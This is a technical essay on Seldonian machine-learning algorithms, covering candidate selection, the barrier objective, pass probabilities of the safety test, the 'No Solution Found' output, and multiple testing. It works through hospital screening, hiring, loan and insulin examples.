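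A correct theorem does not protect a hospital from a program that computes the bound wrongly. In *End-to-end Verification of Code for Statistical Tests*, Moss, Norrish and Yeager set out a plan to verify the mathematics, the algorithm in exact arithmetic, the algorithm in the computer's rounded arithmetic, and the compiled code. Rounding errors can build up when a program adds many numbers, and their slides report an experiment that measured this effect in 10,000 sums of a million numbers each. Programmers seldom use the methods that avoid it because they are slower and harder to write. For an average of 1,000 values in double precision, the usual format for such work, the rounding error would be billions of times smaller than the 0.0013 by which the hospital's model passed. A mistake in the range or in the number of ill patients would matter far more.

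## Candidate selection

Candidate selection should produce a solution θc that scores well on the primary objective f and is likely to pass the safety test. These aims often conflict. In the screening example, a model that flags nobody raises no false alarms but always fails the test, while a model that flags everybody always passes because it misses no ill patients, but has a false alarm rate of 100%.

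The safety guarantee comes from the safety test alone, so a poor candidate makes the algorithm less useful without weakening the guarantee. Designers can therefore use rules of thumb in candidate selection that would be unacceptable in the test.

### Predicting the result of the test

The hospital could choose the model with the fewest false alarms among those that miss at most 10% of the ill patients in D1. Reducing false alarms usually means missing more ill patients, so this model would miss close to 10%. But the safety test adds a margin to the measured rate. With the t bound, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 ill patients in the safety data D2, a model passes only if it misses at most 85 of them. A model with a true miss rate of 10% passes in about 6% of samples.

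Candidate selection therefore imitates the test. It can use the formula for the test's bound and the size of D2, but not the data in D2. For each solution it considers, the general algorithm of Thomas and colleagues computes the mean and the standard deviation s of ĝ on D1 and predicts the upper bound as

U_pred(θ) = (mean of ĝ on D1) + 2 × (s / √|D2|) × t(1 − δ, |D2| − 1).

Apart from the factor of 2, this is the t bound from the safety test. For the hospital, |D2| again counts only ill patients.

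Suppose that 250 of the hospital's 1,250 ill patients are in D1 and 1,000 are in D2. A model that misses 15 of the 250 has an average ĝ of −0.04 and a standard deviation of about 0.238. The safety test's margin should be about 0.0124, which the formula doubles to 0.0248. The predicted bound is −0.0152, which is below zero, so the model is predicted to pass the test. A model can miss at most 18 of the 250 (7.2%) and still be predicted to pass. Without the doubling, it could miss 21 (8.4%).

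Thomas and colleagues double the margin because a prediction that is too low can make the algorithm return "No Solution Found" frequently. The average on D1 is an estimate, and the average on D2 will differ from it. Without the doubling, a model that barely passes the prediction has no room for its average to be worse on D2 than on D1.

### The barrier objective

Candidate selection now has to find the model with the best f among those that pass the prediction. Many standard search methods cannot handle such a condition, so the designer builds it into the score. UMass' *Candidate Selection*, the tutorial page for this step, uses this score:

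- If every predicted bound is at most 0, the score is f̂(θ, D1), the estimate of the primary objective.
- Otherwise, the score is −100,000 minus the sum of the predicted bounds that are above 0.

The large negative constant is a barrier that places every solution predicted to fail the safety test below every solution predicted to pass. The sum guides the search among solutions predicted to fail. A screening model that misses 75 of the 250 ill patients in D1 scores about −100,000.25, and one that misses 50 scores about −100,000.14, so the search moves toward fewer misses. A model that misses 18 is predicted to pass, and its score is the negative of its false alarm rate, such as −0.25. From there on, the search tries to reduce false alarms.

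The sum matters in the tutorial's problem, where the mean squared error must lie between 1.25 and 2.0. The search starts from the least squares line, whose error of about 1 is below the lower limit. Without the sum, every line near the starting point would score −100,000, so the scores would not indicate which way to move. With it, the search found a line with slope 1.06 and intercept 0.58. The true line has slope 1 and intercept 0, so the algorithm met the artificial lower limit by placing a line with nearly the right slope too high.

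The barrier constant has to suit the scale of the objective. Suppose a model predicts house prices with typical errors of $1,000. Its mean squared error is about 1,000,000, so it scores −1,000,000. If the constant is smaller in magnitude than that, the search would prefer a model predicted to fail the safety test. Thomas and colleagues avoid this in their regression algorithms, which minimize the error. A line predicted to fail scores b² plus the amount by which its predicted bound exceeds ε, where b is an upper limit on the size of a prediction error. A line predicted to pass scores its mean squared error, which can't exceed b².

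### How often the candidate passes

The effect of the doubling can be worked out approximately when the constraint binds, meaning that the search could improve f by going past the limit. The search then stops at a solution whose predicted bound is almost exactly 0. Let N be the number of usable data points, p the share of them in D1, σ the standard deviation of ĝ for the candidate, and c the factor on the margin, which is 2 in the formula above. Let z be the normal quantile for 1 − δ, which is 1.28 for δ = 0.1 and 1.645 for δ = 0.05. The calculation has five steps:

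1. The margin in the safety test is M = zσ / √((1 − p)N).
2. The predicted bound is 0, so the average of ĝ on D1 is −cM.
3. The candidate passes the test if the average of ĝ on D2 is at most −M. It can therefore be higher than the average on D1 by up to (c − 1)M.
4. Both averages estimate the same number, g(θc), so their difference is 0 on average. Its variance is σ²/(pN) + σ²/((1 − p)N) = σ² / (p(1 − p)N).
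5. Dividing the allowed difference by the standard deviation of the actual one gives (c − 1)z√p.

If the averages are approximately normal, then

Pr(θc passes) ≈ Φ((c − 1) z √p),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable is at most a given value.

With c = 1, the result is Φ(0), so the candidate passes half the time for any δ and p. The table gives the probabilities for c = 2.

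| Share of data in D1 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72% | 77% | 85% |
| 40% | 79% | 85% | 93% |
| 60% | 84% | 90% | 96% |

A lower δ raises the probability, even though it is a stricter requirement. The factor c multiplies a larger margin, so the search leaves more room between the candidate and the limit.

N does not appear in the formula, so more data does not make the candidate more likely to pass the safety test. With 100 times as much data, the margin and the noise both shrink by a factor of 10, and the search uses the smaller margin to move closer to the limit. In the hospital example, having 125,000 ill patients instead of 1,250 would let the candidate miss 9.7% of the ill patients in D1 instead of 7.2%, but it would still pass only about 77% of the time.

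UMass' *Plotting*, a later page of the tutorial, reports 1,000 runs at each of 12 data sizes, from 32 to 65,536 points, with δ = 0.1 for both limits on the error. The solution rate rises with the amount of data and then stabilizes around 80%. This is close to the 79% that the formula gives when 40% of the data is in D1, as in the tutorial's code. The tutorial's problem suits the formula well because the model has only two parameters and, with plenty of data, only the lower limit on the error binds.

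The same assumptions explain why the failure rate in that experiment was far below δ. With the doubled margin, only about 2% of candidates should break the limit. The safety test then rejects at least 90% of those, so the predicted failure rate is below 0.2%. The highest failure rate observed at any data size was 0.5%, or 5 runs in 1,000.

### Where the calculation does not apply

If the best model for f is comfortably within the limit, the constraint does not bind and the candidate nearly always passes given enough data. If two constraints bind, the candidate must pass both tests, so the solution rate is usually lower. With too little data, no solution is predicted to pass the safety test, so the search returns a candidate that is predicted to fail, and its probability of passing can be close to 0. This explains the rising part of the tutorial's curve.

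The assumption of few parameters matters most. A search favors solutions that happened to do well on D1, so their averages on D1 overstate their performance, and a flexible model makes this worse. Suppose the hospital trains a neural network that memorizes its training data and misses none of the 250 ill patients in D1. Every value of ĝ is then −0.1 and the standard deviation is 0, so the predicted bound is −0.1 for any factor c, because c multiplies a margin of 0. If the network misses 15% of new ill patients, it will almost certainly fail the safety test. A designer can reduce this problem by training on one part of D1 and predicting the test result with the other, since the guarantee allows any use of D1.

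The margin in Hoeffding's bound does not depend on σ, so z in the formula becomes (b − a)√(ln(1/δ)/2) / σ, where b − a is the range of ĝ. For a screening model near the 10% limit and δ = 0.05, this is about 4.1 instead of 1.645, so with c = 2 and 20% of the data in D1, the candidate passes about 97% of the time. But the candidate must then be much further from the limit, so with 1,000 ill patients in D2, it could miss at most about 2% of the ill patients in D1.

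### Slips in the printed pseudocode

The regression algorithms in the 2019 supplement do not quite follow this design as printed. The routine that predicts Hoeffding's bound is captioned as an over-prediction, but its formula has no factor of 2. The routines for both bounds also use |D2|, the number of applicants in D2, as the sample size. The test averages over pairs with one applicant from each group, so its sample size is at most half of |D2|.

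As a result, with groups of equal size, the predicted Hoeffding margin is about 71% of the real one, so candidates would usually fail the test however much data the algorithm had. But in the hiring experiment, this algorithm usually returned a solution once it had enough data, so the code was probably different. For the t bound, the effective factor is about 1.4 instead of 2, which lowers the pass probability from 81% to 64% when each side of the constraint has a failure probability of 0.025.

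The variant that adds a penalty for differences between groups contains another slip. The printed penalty is λ times the average of the absolute differences between paired errors, when it should use the absolute value of the average difference. In the hiring problem, the least squares line has a difference between groups of −0.67 and an average absolute difference of about 1.00. The line ŷ = x treats the groups equally, but its average absolute difference is about 1.13 because its individual errors vary more. The printed penalty would therefore favor the unfair least squares line. The code seems to have used the intended penalty, since a larger λ gave a smaller difference between groups in the published results on real student grades.

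None of these mistakes affects the guarantee, because the safety test computes its own bound on the correct quantity. An equally small mistake in the safety test, such as using the wrong range b, weakens the guarantee.

### Consistency

A Seldonian algorithm is consistent if, whenever some solution θ strictly satisfies every constraint (gᵢ(θ) < 0 for all i), its solution rate tends to 1 as the amount of data grows. Consistency is a minimum standard of usefulness. An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" satisfies every behavioral constraint, but it is not consistent.

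According to the UMass tutorial, the group proved consistency for a similar algorithm in a 2019 NeurIPS paper, but it is still an open question whether the tutorial's algorithm is consistent, even assuming that the search always finds the best-scoring solution. Thomas and colleagues also ask whether doubling the margin in their general algorithm is enough to make the probability of "No Solution Found" go to 0 when some solution has g(θ) below 0 by a fixed amount.

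The calculation above suggests that it is not enough when the constraint binds, because for any fixed factor c, Φ((c − 1)z√p) is below 1 and does not depend on the amount of data. The tutorial's results agree with this. The solution rate levels off near 80%, even though many lines satisfy both limits strictly, such as any line with a mean squared error of 1.6. The algorithm does not choose those lines because f rewards a lower error and the search goes as close to 1.25 as the predicted margin allows. This argument is approximate and supported by only one experiment.

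By the same formula, the pass probability tends to 1 if c grows slowly with the amount of data, for example in proportion to the logarithm of N. The distance between the candidate and the limit still shrinks to 0, because √N grows faster than the logarithm. In the tutorial's problem, a factor of about 3.9 would raise the pass probability to 99%. With 65,536 data points, it would raise the candidate's error only from about 1.27 to about 1.29.

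The candidate has to stay cM above the lower limit and cM below the upper one. When data are scarce and the factor M is large, no line can do both, so the algorithm would need more data before it returned its first solution.

### How to split the data

The toolkit's loan example, Seldonian ML's *Tutorial D*, puts 400 of 1,000 people in D1, the same 40% share as in the tutorial's code. The 2019 regression algorithms use 20%. None of these sources derives the share it uses.

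The calculation gives some guidance for a binding constraint. A larger D1 makes the prediction more accurate, but a smaller D2 makes the test's margin wider. Suppose the designer adjusts c so that the candidate passes 80% of the time. The average of ĝ on D1 must then be below 0 by

(z + 0.84/√p) × σ / √((1 − p)N),

where 0.84 is the normal quantile for 80%. For δ = 0.05 this distance is smallest when D1 gets about a third of the data, but the choice hardly matters over a wide range. Any share between 20% and 50% gives a distance within 6% of the minimum. With 10% of the data in D1 the distance is 19% larger than necessary, and with 80% it is about 52% larger.

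Both 20% and 40% are therefore reasonable for the constraint, and the better choice depends on how much training data the model needs. A straight line with two parameters needs little. The loan example trains a model on 59 features with data from 400 people, so a smaller D1 would probably harm that model more.

### Search methods

Finding the best candidate takes more computation than any other step in these algorithms. Thomas and colleagues say it makes the algorithms much slower than ordinary least squares, which could be a problem for very large data sets. In 2019 they used gradient descent for regression and CMA-ES for classification. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that improves the score fastest. CMA-ES is a black-box method, so it needs only the score of each solution and no formula for the slope. It draws a batch of solutions at random around its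 current guess, scores them, moves toward the better ones and adjusts how widely it draws the next batch. CMA-ES suits classification because the share of correct answers changes in jumps as the parameters change, so the slope of that share is zero almost everywhere.

The tutorial uses another black-box method, Powell's method, which searches along one direction at a time. Black-box methods work well for models with a few parameters but become slow for models with thousands or more.

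The Seldonian Toolkit, which Hoag and colleagues built to make Seldonian algorithms available to software engineers, relies mainly on gradient descent. Its core library, the Seldonian Engine, performs candidate selection and the safety test for any model defined by a set of parameters, including neural networks, and can use models from Python libraries such as scikit-learn and PyTorch. A second library, Seldonian Experiments, runs an algorithm many times on different amounts of data.

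Gradient descent works poorly with a barrier. On one side of the barrier the slope depends only on f, and on the other only on the constraints, so the search can jump back and forth across it. The toolkit offers a barrier as an option, but the loan example uses Lagrange multipliers instead. The engine forms the function

L(θ, λ) = loss(θ) + λ × U_pred(θ),

where the loss measures prediction errors and U_pred is the predicted upper bound on g. At each step it changes θ to lower L and changes λ to raise L. While the predicted bound is above 0, λ grows and the constraint counts for more. Once the bound is below 0, λ shrinks again. This λ does the same job as the penalty weight that users of standard methods have to guess, but the algorithm adjusts it using the data.

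In the loan example, the constraint requires that the rates at which the model labels men and women as high credit risks have a ratio of at least 0.9. The search starts from the unconstrained fit and takes 1,500 steps. The engine records the loss, λ and the predicted bound at every step, so the user can see whether the search ever reached a model predicted to pass the safety test.

A search can also stop at a candidate that is safe but less accurate than it could be. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial C* runs the engine on the problem with limits of 1.25 and 2.0, using 400 points for candidate selection, 600 for the safety test and 200 steps of gradient descent. The result is an almost flat line with a mean squared error of 1.56 on the candidate data, which easily passes the test. But a candidate with an error of about 1.47 would also have been predicted to pass, even with a doubled margin, so the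 search gave up some accuracy unnecessarily.

When the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", Seldonian ML suggests trying more steps or different learning rates, which control the size of each step. This is harmless if the search never found a model predicted to pass the safety test, because the user is reacting only to D1. If the candidate was predicted to pass but failed the safety test, trying again on the same data would reuse D2 and void the guarantee.

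The toolkit's loan experiment treats its 1,000 people as the whole population and draws 50 new data sets from them. It runs the algorithm on 15 different fractions of each data set, for 750 runs in total. According to the tutorial, the failure rate counts only the runs that returned a solution, so it can exceed δ even when the algorithm satisfies its constraint.

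## Returning No Solution Found

When the candidate solution fails the safety test, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" (NSF). This output allows the guarantee to hold for any amount of data and any constraint function, but it leaves the user without a model.

### NSF as a member of the solution set

In the Seldonian optimization problem, an algorithm must turn every data set into a member of Θ. Thomas and colleagues therefore add two lines to the definitions:

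NSF ∈ Θ, and gᵢ(NSF) ≤ 0 for every i.

In the second line, the designer stipulates a value for NSF that counts as acceptable, because NSF is not a model and has no miss rate for the hospital to measure.

Without the option to return No Solution Found, some problems would have no Seldonian algorithm. For example, if no model can satisfy all the constraints, every algorithm would always return an unacceptable model, so none could satisfy the constraints with probability 1 − δ.

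The same difficulty can arise even when an acceptable model always exists. Suppose the hospital must choose model A or model B, and the two never miss the same patient. In one possible population A misses 5% of ill patients and B misses 15%, and in another the rates are reversed. The hospital does not know which population it serves. With records of only 10 ill patients, the best rule is to pick the model with fewer misses and toss a coin if they tie. This rule picks the wrong model about 24% of the time. The hospital needs records of about 50 ill patients to reduce the error rate to 5%. With fewer records, no algorithm that has to return A or B can satisfy the constraint for δ = 0.05 in both populations.

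Once NSF is in Θ, a Seldonian algorithm exists for every problem, because an algorithm can ignore its data and always return NSF. This algorithm has Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) = 1 for every i, which is at least 1 − δᵢ for any δᵢ.

### Seldonian algorithms that are useless

The same proof shows that a useless algorithm can be Seldonian, so we can't judge an algorithm's usefulness from the guarantee alone. Another example is an algorithm that ignores the data, returns NSF with probability 95%, and otherwise returns a model that flags nobody. Every model it returns misses every ill patient, but it returns a model in only 5% of runs, so it is Seldonian for δ = 0.05.

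Thomas and colleagues answer that a properly designed problem has an objective f that gives the trivial algorithm a low score, so designers have a reason to look for an algorithm that returns NSF less often. This answer depends on how the designer scores NSF. The hospital's objective is the negative of the average false alarm rate. NSF raises no false alarms, so if the designer scores it as 0, the trivial algorithm gets the best possible score. The objective they give for regression, the negative mean squared error of the returned line, is undefined for NSF because NSF makes no predictions.

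The designer has to choose a score for NSF, and the choice can decide which algorithm looks better. Suppose a model's score is minus its false alarm rate. One algorithm returns a model in 80% of runs, with an average false alarm rate of 25%, and a more cautious one returns a model in 50% of runs, with a rate of 20%. If NSF scores −1, the same as a model that flags everybody, the first algorithm averages −0.40 and the second −0.60. If NSF scores −0.3, they average −0.26 and −0.25, so the cautious one scores slightly higher. The score for NSF is a weight, much like λ in a penalty, but a bad choice only leads the designer to a less useful algorithm, whereas a bad choice of λ can lead to an unacceptable model.

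### Four causes

An algorithm can return NSF for at least four reasons.

**Too little data.** With δ = 0.05 and fewer than 150 ill patients in the safety data, Hoeffding's margin is more than 10 percentage points, so even a model that misses nobody fails the hospital's test. With the exact binomial bound, such a model can pass once there are 29 ill patients. A user can work out these minimum numbers before collecting data, because they depend only on the limit, δ and the type of bound.

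An algorithm may return No Solution Found because no acceptable solution exists. The hospital can always satisfy its original constraint with a model that flags everybody. But if it also requires a false alarm rate of at most 5%, its medical tests may not be informative enough for any model to meet both limits. Under one of the constraints in the insulin experiments, most simulated patients had no suitable new policy.

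An acceptable model can fail the safety test because of an unlucky sample. With 1,000 ill patients, a model passes the t test if it misses at most 85. A model with a true miss rate of 8% is acceptable, but it misses 86 or more in about a quarter of samples.

**A poor candidate.** Acceptable models may exist, and the data may be sufficient to prove it, but candidate selection proposes a model that isn't one of them. Thomas and colleagues ran into this problem with their 2015 algorithm. When they had few trajectories, the search tended to find a policy that seemed certain to pass the safety test and then failed it. They responded by limiting how far the candidate could move from the initial policy π₀, using the mixture

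μ(a|s) = α π(a|s) + (1 − α) π₀(a|s).

If the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time and α = 0.5, the mixed policy must take it between 20% and 70% of the time. α was chosen by cross-validation, which means repeatedly searching with one part of the training set and checking the result on the rest. With this method, the version with the exact bound needed 400 trajectories instead of 900 to find an improvement in the car problem.

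The four causes call for different responses, but the algorithm returns the same output for all of them. Suppose the safety data contain 500 ill patients and the candidate misses 45 (9%). The t bound on its miss rate is 11.1%, so the algorithm returns NSF. The true rate could be 8%, since a model with that rate misses at least 45 patients in about 23% of samples. It could also be 11%, since a model with that rate misses 45 or fewer in about 9% of samples. Even if the hospital knew the true rate, it would not know whether candidate selection had overlooked a better model.

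In the tutorial for the group's Seldonian ML software, a failed run returns only the value "False" and the text "NSF", and the user has to call a separate function to see the upper bound for each constraint. Thomas and colleagues list as an open question how an algorithm could explain an NSF to its user, for example by indicating whether the constraints conflict or there is too little data.

### Two demands that no model can meet

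In the hiring regression, the cause of No Solution Found is known. The company cannot limit both the difference in average predictions and the difference in average errors to 0.1, because the two differences are always 2 apart, even for a model that uses each applicant's group as an input.

For a line ŷ = ax + b, the difference in predictions is 2a and the difference in errors is 2a − 2. The first demand is met only when a is between −0.05 and 0.05, and the second only when a is between 0.95 and 1.05.

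The same conflict appears in the safety data. For any candidate, the two measured differences are exactly as far apart as the average aptitudes in the test's pairs of applicants. A candidate can pass only if both measured differences are within 0.1 of zero, so the average aptitudes in the sample must differ by at most 0.2. With 1,000 applicants, 80% of them in the safety data, there are 400 pairs, and the measured gap in aptitude has a standard error of about 0.07. A gap of 0.2 would be 25 standard errors below the true gap. In practice, the algorithm will return NSF every time.

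A penalty method gives no such warning. If the company subtracts both differences from the objective with equal weights, the total penalty is proportional to |2a| + |2a − 2|. This sum is 2 for every slope between 0 and 1, so the penalties don't affect the choice within that range, and training returns the least squares line, which has slope 2/3. The predictions then differ by 1.33 and the errors by 0.67.

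Thomas and colleagues say that with NSF an algorithm can effectively tell its user "I cannot do that." That is correct here, but the company would also get NSF if it had made only the second demand and had too few applicants. It could tell the two cases apart if it could see the upper bounds on g for several amounts of data. The table gives the bound for the line ŷ = x when the company limits only the difference in errors, and the larger of the two bounds for the best compromise, ŷ = x/2, when it makes both demands. The bounds are calculated with δ = 0.05 for each demand, assuming that measured differences equal the true ones.

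| Pairs in the safety data | Errors only | Both demands |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | −0.01 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | −0.07 | 0.92 |

Collecting more data brings the bound below 0 if the problem is a shortage of data, but if the demands conflict, the bound levels off at 0.9 however much data the company collects.

### Keeping the current policy

The consequences of returning NSF depend on what the user does next. Thomas and colleagues consider the NSF option most applicable where returning NSF does not itself cause bad behavior. They write that this is usually true when the algorithm is trying to improve on an existing way of making decisions, θ₀. In the diabetes application, returning NSF leaves the physician's insulin policy unchanged.

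The constraint there measures how much worse a new policy is than the current one. If NSF means keeping θ₀, then g(NSF) = g(θ₀) = 0, so the stipulation that g(NSF) ≤ 0 is true by definition. This algorithm can keep the current policy only by returning NSF. It accepts a new policy only if a lower bound on that policy's score is at least as high as an upper bound on the current policy's score. An exact copy of the current policy would fail this test, because its lower bound would be below its own upper bound.

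With an absolute limit, the stipulation can be false. Suppose the limit is 10% and the hospital's doctors miss 15% of ill patients without a model. If the algorithm returns NSF, they go on missing 15%, but the framework counts the limit as satisfied. The rejected model may have had a true miss rate of 11%, which breaks the limit but is better than current practice. The hospital could instead use a relative constraint, g(θ) = r(θ) − r(θ₀), where r(θ₀) is the doctors' miss rate. With enough data, it could then adopt the model, but it would also have to accept one that misses 14.9%.

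A fallback also lets the user collect more data. After an NSF, the Daedalus algorithm keeps running its best policy so far and gathers trajectories to select the next candidate, so an NSF only delays an improvement.

This works only if the fallback varies its decisions, because records from a single pair of insulin settings contain no evidence about any others. Thomas and colleagues assume that the settings vary at random from day to day within a range a physician has chosen.

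### When there is no fallback

Thomas and colleagues concede that the formulation "may not be viable" for applications in which somebody must make a decision other than NSF. They give no example, but a new clinic that has never screened for the disease illustrates the problem. If 20,000 people visit the clinic each year and 1,000 of them are ill, a model with a true miss rate of 12% would find 880 of the ill patients, while no screening would find none. Yet the clinic's constraint classes the model as unacceptable and NSF as acceptable.

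The clinic has one safe option, sending everybody to a doctor. That policy misses nobody, but it means examining 19,000 healthy people, compared with 4,750 if a model has a false alarm rate of 25%. So "no fallback" often means that the safe fallback is too expensive. In other cases every option can do harm. A company that gets no hiring model still has to choose among its applicants, perhaps with managers whose own bias nobody has measured.

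A Seldonian algorithm can also return NSF when its candidate model is good. With 1,000 ill patients in the safety data, the t test rejects a model with a true miss rate of 8% about a quarter of the time, and Hoeffding's test rejects it about 98% of the time. The user sets δ to limit the probability of returning an unacceptable model, but no setting limits the probability of withholding an acceptable one. This imbalance makes sense for an insulin policy that already works tolerably well, but it is much harder to defend for the new clinic, where each year of delay leaves 1,000 ill people unscreened.

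### Abstaining on single cases

Some classifiers can decline to answer for a particular input and pass the case to a person. The engineer C. K. Chow analyzed this option in 1970, and researchers now call it selective classification or classification with a reject option. Such a classifier decides case by case, whereas a Seldonian algorithm decides once, before anyone uses the model, whether to return it. A medical classifier that can abstain might refer 20% of patients to a doctor and still handle the other 80%, but NSF leaves every patient without a model.

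Abstention can sometimes prevent an NSF. Suppose a model misses 120 of 1,000 ill patients, and 100 of those 120 are among the 200 with borderline results. If the model refers everybody with borderline results to a doctor, it misses only 20, or 2%, and easily satisfies the hospital's constraint. A Seldonian algorithm could include such models in Θ and run the usual safety test on them, counting referrals as flags.

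A classifier that can abstain avoids all mistakes if it never answers, so researchers report its coverage, the share of cases it answers, together with its error rate. The solution rate plays the same role for a Seldonian algorithm.

### What the user can do next

More data helps if the algorithm had too little or the sample was unlucky. The original guarantee still holds for each run if the user tests the new candidate on new safety data, but each further run is another chance to return a bad model. The amount of data needed depends on how far the candidate is below the limit. The table shows how many ill patients the safety data must contain for a candidate to have a 50% chance of passing the t test with a limit of 10% and δ = 0.05.

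| Candidate's true miss rate | Ill patients needed |
|---|---|
| 6% | about 100 |
| 8% | about 500 |
| 9% | about 2,200 |
| 9.5% | about 9,300 |
| above 10% | no number is enough |

Loosening the tolerance changes what the hospital promises. The candidate that missed 45 of 500 patients had an upper bound of 11.1%, so the hospital could keep this model and raise its limit to 11.1%. The probability that the true miss rate is above the new limit is still at most about 5%, because that happens only if the bound has failed. But a limit that is always raised to match the bound cannot rule out any model. If the hospital instead reruns the whole algorithm with the looser limit, it gets a second candidate, and testing that candidate on the same safety data weakens the guarantee.

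Changing δ afterward is worse. The same candidate would pass with the original 10% limit if δ were about 0.22, so the hospital might be tempted to report that value. If it would have accepted any δ up to 0.25, a model with a true rate just above 10% would pass in about 25% of samples, whatever δ the hospital reports. The real probability of failure depends on the largest δ the user would have accepted, so the user has to fix δ before seeing the result.

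The user can also switch to a weaker guarantee. Replacing Hoeffding's bound with the t bound makes the guarantee approximate. The weakest version that Thomas and colleagues discuss rules out only solutions that the data show to be unacceptable, so collecting less data would let the hospital use more models instead of fewer. With only 10 ill patients, for example, a model that missed 3 of them would be allowed, because the t-based lower bound on its miss rate is about 2%.

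Thomas and colleagues also consider dropping the constraints and using ordinary least squares when data are scarce, but they reject the idea, arguing that a lack of data does not oblige anyone to use a method without guarantees. Their argument is convincing if the user can wait or has a tolerable fallback. The new clinic cannot wait and has no such fallback, so it would have to compare the expected harm of an unproven model with the harm of having none, a comparison that is not part of g or δ.

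## Testing several candidates instead of one

When the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", many users will want to try again. The proof of the safety test covers only one candidate tested once, so each further attempt adds to the risk of accepting an unsafe candidate. A stricter test can account for this, and some designs test several candidates from the start.

### Trying again with new data

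Suppose the hospital's candidate selection keeps proposing unsafe models, and each has a 5% chance of passing the safety test. If the hospital collects new safety data for every attempt, the chance that 14 such models all fail is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 51%.

Retrying until a candidate passes also removes the protection that NSF gives. In the earlier example where 90 of 100 candidates are unsafe, a single run returns an unsafe model 4.5% of the time. If a hospital repeats the run until a model passes, it always ends up with a model, and that model is unsafe 36% of the time.

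*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) retries in this way when training neural networks to control simulated robots. It tests each candidate in random scenarios, and the candidate passes if it never breaks a safety rule or falls below a minimum reward. If a candidate fails, the algorithm adds the scenarios it failed to the training set, trains a new candidate and tests it in new scenarios. The stated guarantee is 99% confidence that the returned policy fails in at most 1% of scenarios.

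The printed proof relies on the guarantee for a single test, no matter how many candidates were tested before. If every candidate were unacceptable and had a 1% chance of passing, there would be an 18% chance that at least one of 20 passed. The real risk is probably much smaller because, according to Curcio and colleagues, a policy must succeed in well over 1,000 consecutive scenarios to pass. A policy that fails in just over 1% of scenarios would succeed in 1,000 in a row less than once in 20,000 attempts.

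Closing the gap in the proof also takes little extra data. The algorithm could use δ/2 for the first test, δ/4 for the second, δ/8 for the third and so on. These levels never add up to more than δ, so by Boole's inequality the probability of ever accepting an unacceptable policy is at most δ, however many attempts the algorithm makes. When a test allows no failures and the limit is 1%, each halving of δ requires 69 more scenarios.

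### Trying again with the same data

New patients are harder to get than simulated scenarios, so the hospital may want to reuse its safety data. If it chooses k candidates using only D1, then tests them one after another on the same D2, the probability of accepting an unsafe model is at most kδ, by Boole's inequality. For 14 candidates and δ = 0.05, this limit is 70%. The real risk is lower if the candidates make similar mistakes, but the hospital does not know by how much.

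Testing each candidate at level δ/k restores the original guarantee, because k probabilities of at most δ/k add up to at most δ. The table shows how this affects Hoeffding's test with 1,000 ill patients, a limit of 10% and δ = 0.05.

| Candidates | Level for each test | Margin (percentage points) | Most misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.9 | 61 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 4.8 | 52 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 5.5 | 45 |
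| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 7.0 | 29 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 9.2 | 8 |

The margin grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of k/δ. A thousand candidates cost less than twice the margin of one.

The t bound is less reliable when many candidates are tested, because each must then pass at a stricter level. That level depends on the far tail of the distribution, where the normal approximation is least accurate. With 500 ill patients, the t test is nearly accurate for a single candidate, but with 20 candidates, a model just above the 10% limit passes in about 0.8% of samples instead of the intended 0.25%.

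### What the user may see between attempts

Boole's inequality applies only to a list of candidates that the test data did not influence. A user who learns only that a candidate failed still meets this condition. For example, the hospital could write down in advance that it will try model A, then B if A fails, then C if B fails. After a failure, it just moves to the next model on the list, which was complete before anyone used D2.

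This argument fails if the hospital sees each model's score before choosing the next model. It might try one model if A missed 90 of the 1,000 ill patients and a different one if A missed 140. The list must then include every model that the hospital could have tried after any possible result. Suppose it plans three attempts and a failed model can have any of 992 different miss counts. There are then 1 + 992 + 992² possible candidates, or almost a million. Testing at δ/3 does not cover that many. Covering them all by the same argument would require the test in the last row of the table, which allows only 8 misses.

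A hospital that makes small random changes to a model, and keeps each change that reduces the misses in D2, is training on D2, so part of the improvement will be luck. If the hospital can also see which patients the model missed, it could add a rule that flags exactly those patients. The next model would miss nobody in D2 but be hardly any better for new patients.

It is harder to give users a helpful explanation of a No Solution Found (NSF) result because each detail about why a candidate failed is information about D2, the safety-test data. The user can act on it safely only if the next test uses new data.

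After a No Solution Found result, the 2015 Daedalus algorithm keeps its test trajectories, adds new ones and tests another candidate, which it chooses using only the training trajectories. Once it adopts a policy, it discards the test trajectories, because the new policy will generate the next training data and the old test results would therefore influence later candidates.

### A short list tested on all the data

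The reinforcement learning algorithm in the 2019 supplement takes a list of l candidates from the user and tests all of them on every record, without splitting the data. Thomas and colleagues say the design works mainly for users who have a few ideas about how to improve the current policy.

Each candidate is a probability distribution over policies. In the diabetes application, a policy is one way of calculating insulin doses, and the current treatment draws a policy at random each day from a distribution μ_b. The data contain the policy P used on each of m days and the history H that followed. The candidates, μ₁ to μ_l, may include only policies that could have been drawn from μ_b. For each constraint j, the user supplies a probability δⱼ and a score rⱼ, which is higher when there is less undesirable behavior.

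The algorithm has five steps:

1. **Bound the current treatment.** For each constraint, average the score rⱼ over all m days and use the t bound to compute βⱼ, an upper bound on the current treatment's expected score.
2. **Estimate each candidate's scores.** Use importance sampling to estimate what each candidate would have scored, based on the days recorded under the current treatment.
3. **Remove unproven candidates.** Compute a lower bound on each candidate's expected score with the t bound, and remove the candidate if this is below βⱼ for any constraint.
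4. **Return NSF if nothing remains.**
5. **Choose the best of the rest.** Estimate the expected reward of each remaining candidate, again with importance sampling, and return the one with the highest estimate.

Importance sampling gives more weight to days whose policies the candidate would use more often than the current treatment does. The weight for a day is c × μᵢ(P)/μ_b(P), where c is the probability that the current treatment draws a policy the candidate could use. The algorithm ignores days whose policies the candidate could not use.

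For example, suppose the current treatment draws an insulin setting between 5 and 15, with all values equally likely, and a candidate draws only from 8 to 10.5. The candidate covers a quarter of the range, so it uses each of its values four times as often. Each day with a setting in that range gets a weight of ¼ × 4 = 1, so the estimate is the average score on those days, about 50 out of 200. Each day has a single weight, which avoids the very large products of the 2015 method.

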